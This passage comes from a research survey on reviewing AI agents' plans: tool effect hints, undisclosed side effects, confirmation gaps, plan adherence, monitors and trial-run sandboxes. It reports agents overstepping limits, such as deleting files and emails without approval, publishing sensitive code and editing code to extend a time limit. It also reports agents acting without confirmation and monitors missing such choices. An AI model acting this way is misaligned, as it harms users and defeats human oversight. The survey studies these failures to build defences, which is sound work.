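The specification treats all four flags as advice because the server's author writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them. A post on the protocol's official blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), recounts how its designers debated this. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a host could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that hosts should ignore flags from untrusted servers. The designers decided to call every flag a hint and tell hosts to distrust the hints unless they trust the server. A company that runs its own servers can therefore reasonably rely on their flags. If a safeguard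 works only when a flag is true, the post recommends moving the safeguard to a system that can enforce it, such as the network controls.

If a tool is wrongly marked as read-only, the plan can omit a consequential effect. This is much worse than the needless warning that results from wrongly marking a tool as destructive.

### How many tools carry hints

Two large measurements from 2026 seem to disagree about how common hints are. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on July 27 and requested a tool list from all 9,234 remote servers in it. About half responded, and 74.0% of their 98,291 tools had at least one hint. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines. Only 195 started, and 58.8% of their 2,766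 tools had no hints.

Much of the difference comes from one publisher, which supplied 45.0% of the tools in the census and set all four hints on all of them.

| Sample | Tools | Without any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Census of remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same census without its largest publisher | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Random draw of locally installed servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| 100 popular servers on GitHub | 1,856 | 82.5% |

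The remaining gap between the census and the random draw is about 12 percentage points. The two cover different kinds of server, but chance could also explain much of the gap. Every server in Afsar's sample put hints on all of its tools or on none, so the 2,766 tools reflect only 194 decisions by server authors. One server offered 300 tools, so the result would have moved by 11 percentage points if its author had decided the other way.

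The last row comes from *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which selected servers by their popularity on GitHub. The figure is surprisingly high, because Afsar had found that tools from a hand-picked set of well-known servers lacked hints less often (41.5%) than those in the random draw. The GitHub sample may be older, since the researchers were searching for reported vulnerabilities in February 2026. Leaving aside the one huge publisher, probably about half of all tools carry no hints, and possibly more.

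A reviewer cares most about the destructive hint. In the census, the hint appears on 65.8% of tools, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes it meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructive hint that applies, and only 3.1% are marked as destructive. Excluding the largest publisher hardly changes these two figures (11.7% and 3.2%). The low figures are partly harmless, because a tool that really is read-only doesn't need the hint.

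Trofimov and Novikov point out that even all four hints together cannot express how to compensate for an effect or who will be able to see it.

### Whether the descriptions are true

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with what their code does. Part of their test requires the description to disclose every effect the code produces, a requirement with the same form as the definition of a complete plan. They had a language model read each tool's code, including the functions it calls, and judge whether the description matched.

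The model flagged 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%) as having descriptions that didn't match their code. A manual check of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged tools found 8 false alarms and 5 missed mismatches. If those error rates hold throughout, the true share is about 13%.

Most mismatches were about what the tool is for, and many descriptions listed features that didn't exist. Undisclosed side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the mismatches, or just under 3% of all the tools. One tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" but uploaded the file to an outside service. Another was described as saving program code to a file but also changed the file's permissions. A third tool's description said the user would have to approve every order on a financial exchange, but the tool submitted orders without approval.

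Many of these mismatches are probably accidental, since a developer can easily change the code and forget to update the description. But an agent that plans to convert a confidential contract with the PDF tool will unknowingly leave the upload out of its plan.

### Who asks before a destructive call

An incomplete plan would matter less if the server or host always asked the user before a destructive call ran. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They also found that 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits have no approval step by default.

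Servers and hosts tend to leave the confirmation of destructive calls to each other. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". A server can send the user a question through the host, but many hosts don't relay such questions. Of 168 destructive tools that request confirmation from the user by default, 130 can still run when the host can't relay the request. Most of those 130 then accept a confirmation flag that the model can set itself.

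Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, the tool would run with no enforced human approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowered the share to 47.5%. These are shares of software combinations, not of actual use, and users can turn approvals on.

The hints could help a lot here, but hosts mostly ignore them. Only one of the 41 hosts, OpenAI's Codex CLI, based its decision to prompt on whether a tool was marked destructive. If every host prompted unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. But users would also face many more prompts, which would make reviewer fatigue worse. For tools that an automated filter wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs requiring the user to answer would rise from 32.5% to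 82.6%.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe. Including tools the filter missed raises this to at least 10.6%. Some of these hints may be false only under the study's definition of "destructive", which includes sending messages.

Showing the hints to the model instead of the host doesn't seem to help much. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added the hints to the descriptions of 128 simulated tools and found no measurable change in the behaviour of eight models. Most of the models were small, and none were told to use the hints, so a larger model with a clear instruction might do better.

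### From typed programs to typed tools

Programming languages have a more precise way to describe effects. A type tells the compiler what kind of value a piece of code produces, so that it can reject an attempt to multiply a date by a name. In 1988, John Lucassen and David Gifford described a system that also tracks effects, meaning which regions of memory a piece of code may read or write. The compiler can then work out the effects of a program from its parts. For two steps in a row,

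effects(A, then B) = effects(A) ∪ effects(B).

The compiler can also determine when it is safe to change the order of two operations, A and B. If A writes to a region that B reads, B must run after A, but the order doesn't matter if neither writes to anything the other uses.

*Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies this idea to agents' tools in EffectWorld, which it introduced in October. EffectWorld is a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendar, email and tasks, plus an online shop with 17 more. Each tool belongs to one of four classes, and each class has a rule for the agent.

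| Class | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer from its inputs alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Find events | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Read the data first |
| Destructive | Deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Send an email | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

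Sending an email counts as destructive here because the sender can't undo it once the recipients have read it. Whether an action can be undone is a better guide for a reviewer than MCP's distinction between removing and adding.

Each tool also has an idempotency flag and a footprint, which lists the resources the tool reads and writes. The footprint depends on the inputs. The tool for updating an event reads and writes only the event whose number it receives, while the tool for finding events reads all of them.

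A program uses these declarations to check recorded runs, so no person or language model has to judge the results. It replays the agent's calls from the same starting state and tests three rules: the user confirmed every destructive call, the agent never repeated a non-idempotent write, and the agent read the relevant data before each write. The program also fails a run if anything outside the goal has changed.

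### Computing the effects of a plan

EffectWorld checks runs after they happen, but a program could use the same kind of declarations beforehand to compute a plan's list of effects. Suppose a user asks an agent to move the budget meeting to 3pm and tell the two people attending, Ana and Ben. The agent plans three calls:

| Call | Class | Reads | Changes | Safe to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find "budget meeting" | Read | All events | Nothing | Yes |
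| Move event 17 to 3pm | Write | Event 17 | Event 17 | Yes |
| Email Ana and Ben | Destructive | Nothing | Sent mail, Ana's inbox, Ben's inbox | No |

The program combines the changes:

∅ ∪ {event 17} ∪ {sent mail, Ana's inbox, Ben's inbox} = {event 17, sent mail, Ana's inbox, Ben's inbox}.

From this and the other columns, the program can write the entries for the reviewer: "Moves event 17 to 3pm, which you can reverse. Sends an email to Ana and Ben, which you can't take back. If the sending step runs twice, they get two emails." The list would include the email even if the agent described its plan only as "reschedule the budget meeting", because the program works from the calls, not the agent's summary.

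If the agent hasn't looked up the meeting yet, it doesn't know the event's number. EffectWorld puts a wildcard in the footprint in such cases, so the entry would become "may change any event", which is complete but too vague to be much use. Letting the agent look up the meeting before it submits the plan is harmless here and narrows the entry to one event.

Other designs use similar declarations to control individual calls. *PACE* (2026) expands each proposed call into "effect atoms" before deciding whether to allow it. *L3M* (2026) offers the model only tools whose footprints fall within its permissions.

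Footprints could even have revealed the billing job in the disk-space case. If the company had a declaration for that job, a program could compare what the plan changes with what the job reads:

changes(plan) ∩ reads(billing) = {old logs}.

There is an overlap, so the program would warn the administrator. EffectWorld already makes this kind of comparison to put calls in a safe order. But it has declarations only for the agent's own tools, and a billing job set up years ago is unlikely to have one. Someone would have to write declarations for the programs that depend on the data as well as for the tools that change it.

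### Confirmation with unfamiliar tools

An agent that had learned to ask before every destructive action could be fairly safe even with an incomplete plan. Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether this habit carries over to new tools. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the office tools and then tested it in the shop, whose tools were not part of that training.

Before training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 office tasks. Training almost eliminated these calls in the office tasks but increased them in the shop tasks, from 7 in 547 tasks to 24 and 37 in two trained versions. The trained versions were better at the shop tasks overall, but when the task was to buy something, they often paid without asking.

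The researchers suspected that the model had tied the habit to the names of particular tools. They trained another version with each tool's class stated in its description and some of the office tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed calls, down from 24, but the difference was not statistically significant. A further version, trained to decline requests that none of its tools could serve, made 64.

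Three other small models also made more unconfirmed calls in the shop after training, though they had failed most of the shop tasks beforehand and so had fewer chances to go wrong. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may generalise better. But in *CAREFUL-Bench*, Claude Haiku 5.5 obtained confirmation for only 3.8% of its destructive calls when it had a simulated user who would answer. Users had explicitly requested most of those actions, so asking again would often have been pointless.

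A host can require confirmation for every call to a tool whose declaration marks it as destructive. This works whatever the tool's name is and doesn't rely on the model's learned habits.

### False and coarse declarations

A program that computes a plan's effects from its tools' declarations misses any effect the tools don't declare. The PDF converter doesn't declare its upload, so the program would report that the plan reads one file, creates another, and sends nothing off the computer. The agent's own summary omits the upload too, but the omission is more convincing in the program's neat table, which a reviewer has good reason to trust more because it covers every call in the plan.

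A declaration can also be accurate but not detailed enough. Many calendar services send notices automatically when a meeting moves. If the declaration for moving an event covers only the event, the list for the three-call plan omits these notices, and Ana and Ben get two messages each. In the PocketOS case, a declaration that the tool deletes a storage volume would have been accurate, but the reviewer would also have needed to know that the deletion included the volume's backups.

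Some of this coarseness comes from disagreement about which actions are destructive. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, two people and two language models independently classified 49 tools that change something as destructive or not, and all four agreed on 38. They disagreed about overwriting a file, removing an empty folder and filing a support ticket, among others. The researchers counted a tool as destructive if any of the four labeled it that way, which is safer for a plan but adds warnings.

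Software can check some declarations against the code. In *L3M*, the system won't start if a tool is labeled as easier to undo than its declared effects allow. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and Xu (2026) have the agent write its actions as code in a version of Scala whose compiler tracks which resources each part can use. The compiler can guarantee, for example, that a function processing confidential data can't send that data anywhere. Such a check would catch a converter that secretly uploads files, if the converter were written in the same language. It can't establish what an outside calendar service does after it receives a request.

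A plan can at least show the reviewer where each entry comes from. An entry might read, "Creates one file, according to the tool's maker; nobody has checked whether it also sends data elsewhere." This tells a reviewer with a confidential contract what is unknown, so they can ask where the data goes. For a tool with no hints, an entry based on MCP's defaults might read, "May delete data and contact outside systems." That discloses the uncertainty, but about half of all tools have no hints, so a plan that uses several of them could consist mostly of such warnings.

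## Effects lost in the wording or added after approval

An agent can know exactly what its tools do and still submit an incomplete plan, because effects can be lost when it turns the user's goal into a plan or the plan into actions. In their primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does. The agent may misread the goal while planning, or meet errors, fill in missing details or change its approach while working. Approval usually comes between planning and execution, when the reviewer can compare the plan with the goal but not yet with the actions.

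### Short wording

Suppose a plan for a coding job ends with "clean up the environment". The agent may intend only to delete three temporary files, or it may also intend to stop every background program, empty the caches and discard changes not yet saved to the repository. Both fit the wording, but a reviewer in a hurry will probably picture only the temporary files. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts the example that motivated a benchmark of overeager coding agents, in which Claude Code, given a clean-up job, removed every file it found, including the only copy of a production credentials file.

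People summarize their own work in the same way. Passi and Singh point out that the phrase "cleaned the data" in a scientific paper can hide decisions about which measurements counted as errors and how much variation the result could tolerate. A reviewer who approves a plan with the step "clean the data" approves those decisions without knowing what they are.

Designers have good reasons to want short plans. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a plan mode for an agent that works in Microsoft Excel. They limited each plan to at most seven one-sentence steps and told the agent to omit low-level details, so that users could easily read and edit the plan. Twenty-four people each did one spreadsheet task with the plan mode and one without it. They preferred the plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration, but only 10 changed the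 agent's first plan.

The other 14 may simply have liked the plan. The study didn't compare short plans with long ones, and no plan had a deliberately hidden danger, so we can't tell whether short plans lead people to approve too much. But the format compresses a lot. In an average session with the plan mode, the agent produced about 11,000 word fragments of reasoning, messages and edits, and the user had at most seven sentences to approve.

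A short plan can still be specific. "Delete the three files that this session created in the temp folder" is one sentence, and it rules out everything else that "clean up" might cover. If the agent already knows which files it means, the more exact wording takes almost no extra effort.

### Choices left open

Sometimes a step is vague because the agent hasn't decided how to carry it out. The third step of the disk-space plan was to change a configuration file so that the disk fills more slowly. The agent could compress new logs, record fewer events or delete each log after 14 days. The last option would leave billing without a full month of logs every month, not just this once. An administrator who approves the step in effect approves all three options.

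*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when an instruction leaves such choices open. The study used 69 routine tasks in software operations, such as deleting a stale branch or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documentation. Every version of a task had the same environment and correct action, but the wording varied in how clearly it specified the action (four levels), how clearly it specified the target (four levels), and the action's reach (a contained system or a shared one). This gave 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts in total.

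Five combinations of model and harness ran the prompts with confirmations turned off. A program then compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. The agents did at least one of these in 27% to 46% of all runs. The paper's headline range, 55.8% to 67.8%, is higher because it covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

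| What the wording varied | Safe successes, clearest or most contained version | Safe successes, vaguest or most far-reaching version |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Reach of the action | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The percentages are shares of the runs in which the agent acted, and a safe success means that it did the right thing and nothing more. Unclear targets did by far the most damage. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one" when several objects fit, agents that acted changed a wrong object 75.1% of the time. Skill helps the agent little here, because the user hasn't said which object they mean and the agent needs to ask.

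The agents also acted about as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), although mistakes on shared systems do more harm. They exceeded the proper scope most often, in 77.2% of runs, on tasks involving infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, where one setting can affect everything that depends on it. One of these tasks, shortening how long a system keeps its debugging logs, closely resembles the third step of the disk-space plan.

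How often an agent asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 10.5% in another, perhaps because OpenAI's harness made asking a more obvious option.

These agents had vague instructions, and nobody reviewed a plan. But if an agent copies "the old branch" from the request into its plan, the user can approve the plan without knowing which branch the agent will delete. If the agent writes the branch's full name, the user can at least notice if it is the wrong one.

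Questions may draw out users' requirements even better than plans do. In the Excel study, users answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. They stated 37% of their new requirements in answers to questions and only 7% after seeing a plan. The agent was told not to repeat a skipped question, but to make an assumption if necessary and include it in the plan. This seems sensible, because the user can still see the assumption and object to it.

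### Exceeding the user's authority

Larger and newer models also go beyond their users' instructions. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They expanded 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into a benchmark of 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare.

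Each task has an "authorization contract" consisting of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and one or more specific actions that the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also publishes sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. The agent can always finish its task without overstepping, and nothing in the test environment blocks the unauthorised actions.

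The four models ran at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, giving 24 configurations with 286 runs each, or 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst. A language model judged the runs and agreed with a human judge on 97 of the 100 that the researchers checked.

Of the completed runs, 19.1% also included an unauthorised action, so success at the task did not mean that the agent had stayed within its limits. The overall rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). On matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague scope, a tempting item next to the one in the task, a shortcut beside a slower official route,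 and outdated documentation.

The researchers built the tasks from known failures, so the 19.2% does not estimate the rate in everyday work. The true rate on these tasks could be higher, because the judge looked only for the unauthorised actions specified in each contract. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports a similar figure for its office tasks, where 15.2% of runs had unauthorised writes. Neither figure measures how often agents depart from approved plans, but both are reasons not to assume that an agent will do only what a plan lists.

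Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The odds were still 40% lower after adjusting for the model, harness, effort and area of work. This doesn't prove that asking prevented the overstepping, because agents may ask more on tasks where they would have behaved well anyway. The simulated user also had a fixed intention and refused every unauthorised proposal, which a busy administrator may not do.

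### How closely agents follow a plan

Even a plan with exact targets describes only what the agent intends to do, and users often complain that agents then do something else. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts about agents. In 11.5% of these, the agent departed from the expected course, such as an approved plan, and in 7.5% it did work outside the task. These are shares of complaints, which overrepresent failures that annoy people enough to post. In a separate survey, 73 experienced users rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice.

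*From Plan to Action* measures adherence more exactly. It covers 21,120 runs in which SWE-agent, a software-repair harness, used one of four models to work on real bugs. The plan came from the system prompt, so the agent didn't write it and nobody approved it. It had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven alternatives: no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with something added, one in a different order, and the standard plan repeated every five steps.

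A program assigned the agent's actions to phases and calculated three scores:

presence = planned phases that occurred / all planned phases

order = most planned phases that first occurred in the right sequence / all planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + unplanned kinds of phase that occurred)

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the presence, order and fidelity scores. If an agent finds the code, patches it and then runs only the project's existing tests, it scores 2/4 for presence and 2/4 for order. Running the existing tests wasn't in the plan, so fidelity is 4/5. Overall compliance is therefore (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.58.

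When the plan was repeated every five steps, average compliance on bugs the agents fixed ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small. On bugs DeepSeek-R1 failed to fix, its average was 0.42. Compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of bugs. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may follow plans more closely.

Some of the departures were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first, which helps confirm what needs fixing. The paper concludes that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. The scores are also very coarse for a reviewer, because an agent carries out the "patch" phase whether it patches one file or twenty unrelated ones.

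The paper also reports that agents fixed fewer bugs with a plan from which the researchers had removed the reproduction or validation phase than with no plan at all. GPT-5 mini did much worse without the validation phase, which it relied on to catch its own incorrect patches, while DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, but in many of its runs it had stopped formatting its tool calls correctly, so its results are weak evidence about planning.

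Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently when they had no plan than when they had a plan that left out only the reproduction phase. An agent may therefore skip a step because the plan omits it. If this also applies to precautions, approving a plan to free disk space that has no backup step could discourage an agent from making a backup it would otherwise have made.

### Surprises and revised plans

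Agents also depart from plans when something unexpected happens. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, in which experiments ran past the time limit the team had set. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit when it should have made the experiments faster.

An agent may also lose track of what the user approved. SmarterArticles recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began deleting them anyway. Her inbox was large, and the agent appears to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed its context. Reminders may help. In *From Plan to Action*, repeating the plan every five steps led all four models to fix more bugs.

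Some systems can return a changed plan to the user partway through a job. In the Excel prototype of Kumar and colleagues, one agent writes the plan and another edits the workbook. The editing agent can read the plan and mark steps as done, but it can't rewrite the steps. A user can approve just the first four steps, for example, inspect the workbook, and then edit the remaining steps or ask the planning agent to revise them. The editing agent resumes when the user executes the plan again. Six of the 24 users ran a plan in parts. They had to choose the stopping point before the run, so the design doesn't guarantee a pause when something unexpected happens.

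*Plover* (2026), a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, can revise a plan during a run, either because the user intervenes or because the system detects a problem. It divides the plan into the steps already carried out, C, and the steps still to come, U. The planner may change U, but C must stay the same:

C(after revision) = C(before revision).

A reviewer needs this division because the decision has changed by the time a revised plan arrives. If the agent has already deleted half of the server's logs, the administrator has to decide what to do now that those logs are gone.

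Not every revision should need fresh approval, or the reviewer will face another long run of prompts. Sharma and Shah link each version of a plan to the original request and say that changes after authorisation may require a new evaluation, but they do not specify when. The definition of a complete plan suggests that the agent should ask again if the revised plan lists a consequential effect that the approved plan did not. It should also ask again if the revision drops a precaution, or if the agent learns that something the reviewer relied on is false, even if the steps stay the same.

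In the disk-space case, the restart might fail because the agent used the wrong name for the logging service. Correcting the name adds no consequential effect, so the agent can carry on. If deleting the logs frees too little space, the agent needs approval before it also deletes old database backups. If it finds before the deletion that another program opened the logs last night, it should stop and report this, even though its three steps are still the ones the administrator approved.

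Stopping can cause harm too. If the agent pauses after shutting down the logging service and before restarting it, a gap in the records that should have lasted two minutes will last until somebody reads the agent's message. A good plan therefore specifies where the agent can safely wait. It can also include responses to likely surprises ("if this frees less than 20 GB, finish the restart and report back"), so that the administrator approves those responses in advance. These rules depend on the agent's cooperation, though technical limits can block some departures from the plan even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

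### Matching the remedy to the cause

An agent may also leave out an effect it knows about, so a reviewer can't rely only on the agent's answers. The best remedy for an omission depends on who has the missing information and when they have it.

| Cause of the omission | Where the missing information is | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Short wording covers several actions | With the agent, when it writes the plan | More detail |
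| The plan leaves a target or scope open | With the user | A question to the user |
| Something unexpected changes the course of the run | Nowhere until the run | Renewed approval |
| The agent doesn't know about an effect, or leaves out one that it knows about | Outside the agent's account | Evidence independent of the agent |

The wrong remedy can make a plan look better without making it more complete. Asking for more detail about the log deletion might produce the names of all 412 files without any mention of billing. Asking a question helps only if the administrator remembers the billing job. Requiring renewed approval for changes to the plan doesn't protect the invoices, because the deletion goes exactly as planned and the agent has no reason to ask again.

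Independent evidence is harder to use than it may seem. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors that read code or the record of an agent's work and look for consequential choices a user should check. In one experiment, the monitor had to find five documented behaviours that the researchers had changed in each software project without causing any existing test to fail. In another, the monitor read a real coding session up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision that led to the objection.

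The researchers also wrote a program that groups the evidence by behaviour before the monitor reads it, which improved most results. Even so, none of the eight models scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure in the test with real sessions. The monitors also review actions the agent has already taken, so a warning about the billing logs could arrive after the agent had deleted them.

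## Reviewing a trial run instead of a description

In a trial run, the command runs first in an isolated copy of the system, so a reviewer can examine its effects and warn of any problem while the original is still intact. The evidence from the trial doesn't depend on what the agent knew about the effects or chose to report.

The idea is older than today's AI agents. In *One-way Isolation*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005) built a Linux environment for trying out unfamiliar software. Programs inside it could read the real files, but any changes they made went to private copies. The user could then inspect the results and keep or discard them.

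A newer tool called "try" does the same for a single command. In *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues give the example of a clean-up script written by a language model. The script is meant to empty only the folder it sits in, but if the user starts it from certain locations, it deletes everything the user has permission to delete. A user who types "try" in front of the command sees a list of deletions that includes the whole home folder, and can reject all the changes or keep some of them. The command doesn't need a "dry run" option to show what it would do, because try runs it in the private copy and lists the changes it made there.

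### One command in CAPER, step by step

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, a system that puts every shell command from a coding agent through a trial run. In their first example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and compile the project again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The first half of this command runs whatever the project's author listed under "clean" in a file called the Makefile. In one project, that deletes a folder of build files, which the second half creates again, but in another the identical command deletes the source code and the repository's history.

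CAPER deals with the command in six steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off, and holds back the output so that the agent can't see it yet.
3. A tracing program records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for instance to open a file, delete one or connect to another computer.
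4. Another program reduces this trace to a short effects report.
5. A second language model, acting as the reviewer, receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command.
6. If the reviewer allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. If the reviewer blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, with an instruction to find a safer way.

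The reviewer needs the short report because a raw trace is mostly noise, such as programs loading their standard libraries. In one of the benchmarks, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report records lasting changes to files, attempts to connect to other computers, the command's output and any reading of credentials. For small text files, it also shows the lines that changed. If a program produced output or tried to send something, the report lists the files the program had read beforehand.

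In one run, an agent started check-deps.py, a script that came with the project and sounds like a routine dependency check. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and then tried to reach another computer. The attempts failed because the network was off, and the reviewer blocked the command.

In another, the user asked for a database migration, which updates a database to a new structure. The command also deleted three tables. The report didn't name the tables, but it showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and that was enough for the reviewer to block the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

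The trial run adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one. The reviewer's decision takes about three seconds, with or without the report.

### The matched tasks

Wu and colleagues built 102 pairs of tasks to test whether the report helps a reviewer separate harmful commands from harmless ones. The dangerous task in each pair consists of a small project and an innocent request to run a particular tool, for example to deploy the project. The tool does the job, but it also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The safe task has the same request and command, but its tool does only the job. The researchers hid the harmful code in a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a chain of scripts, or a compiled program whose source code they had removed. A program checked the files at the end of each run, so the results don't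 rely on a model's judgement.

The researchers varied the information they gave to the same reviewing model. In one version, it had the request, the conversation and the command. In another, it also had a prediction of the command's effects, which the same model had written after reading the command and the files it referred to. In the full version of CAPER, it had the report of observed effects instead of the prediction.

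| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction left the least harm, with four harmed tasks against eight for observation. Each task ran only once, so the difference could easily be chance, but these results give no reason to think that observing a trial run prevents more harm than prediction does.

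The advantage of observation is in the last column, which shows how many safe twins the reviewer blocked. The reviewer blocked one of the 102 with observed effects and 63 with predicted effects, the same number as with no information about effects.

The compiled programs, which the predictor couldn't read, are the clearest example. The reviewer had a perfect safety record on them, since none of the 24 dangerous ones did any harm, but it blocked the safe version of all 24 tasks.

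The result for readable scripts is more surprising. The reviewer blocked 12 of the 26 safe twins even though the predictor could read the whole script, so a lack of information about the code can't explain the blocks. Wu and colleagues think that a prediction leaves the reviewer with doubts that a record of what happened would resolve. Each prediction also covered only a single command, which should be easier to predict than the long sequences of actions in which other predictors have lost track of risks.

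How much the extra blocking costs depends on how common dangerous commands are. Half the tasks in the benchmark are dangerous. Suppose instead that 20 of 1,000 commands are, and that the measured rates still hold:

| | Harms (of 20 dangerous commands) | Harmless commands blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effects | 0.8 | 605 |
| Observed effects | 1.6 | 10 |

A company that chose prediction would block about 760 more harmless commands for each additional harm it avoided. The real number is probably lower, because every harmless twin in the benchmark looks just as suspicious as a dangerous task, and most everyday commands don't. A blocked agent can also look for another way to do the task. Even so, a team would accept such a reviewer only if it were protecting something irreplaceable.

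The results improved further when the reviewer saw only the command and the observed effects. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the reviewer blocked no twins. Perhaps the reviewer had been finding reasons in the conversation to excuse the damage. But the benchmark makes this version look better than it would be in practice, because the damage always falls on a file that the request doesn't mention. Outside the benchmark, a reviewer who doesn't know the request can't tell whether the user wanted a file deleted.

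The reviewer must still judge the observed effects correctly. All eight remaining harms got past a reviewer that had a report on each command. When the report left out the changed lines, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. The whole increase came from overwritten files, for which the report then showed little more than a change in size.

With the report, a weaker reviewing model blocked 4.9% of the twins, down from 53.9% without it, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model seems to have treated nearly every plan as suspect when it had no evidence, and to have approved plans too readily once it had some.

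### A broader set of tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested CAPER on the 682 tasks in the SABER benchmark that need only shell commands. Each task contains an ordinary development request that can lead to harm, such as a leaked credential, lost data or weaker security. Without an approval system, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm. With each of five approval systems that judge only text, the rate was between 14.8% and 18.8%. With CAPER, it was 6.7%.

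The agent also safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), mostly because it declined or stopped to ask the user more often.

One of the five systems was Claude Code's auto mode. Its classifier blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the matched dangerous tasks, and it also blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. When the researchers replaced the classifier with CAPER and kept the same reviewing model, harm on the matched dangerous tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

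### Holding changes for the user

A trial run can also cover a whole session. Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of agents misusing files, built a file system called YoloFS that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent sees its own changes, so it can edit a file, read it back and test it, while the original files stay as they were. The agent can't commit the changes itself. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and commits or discards the changes.

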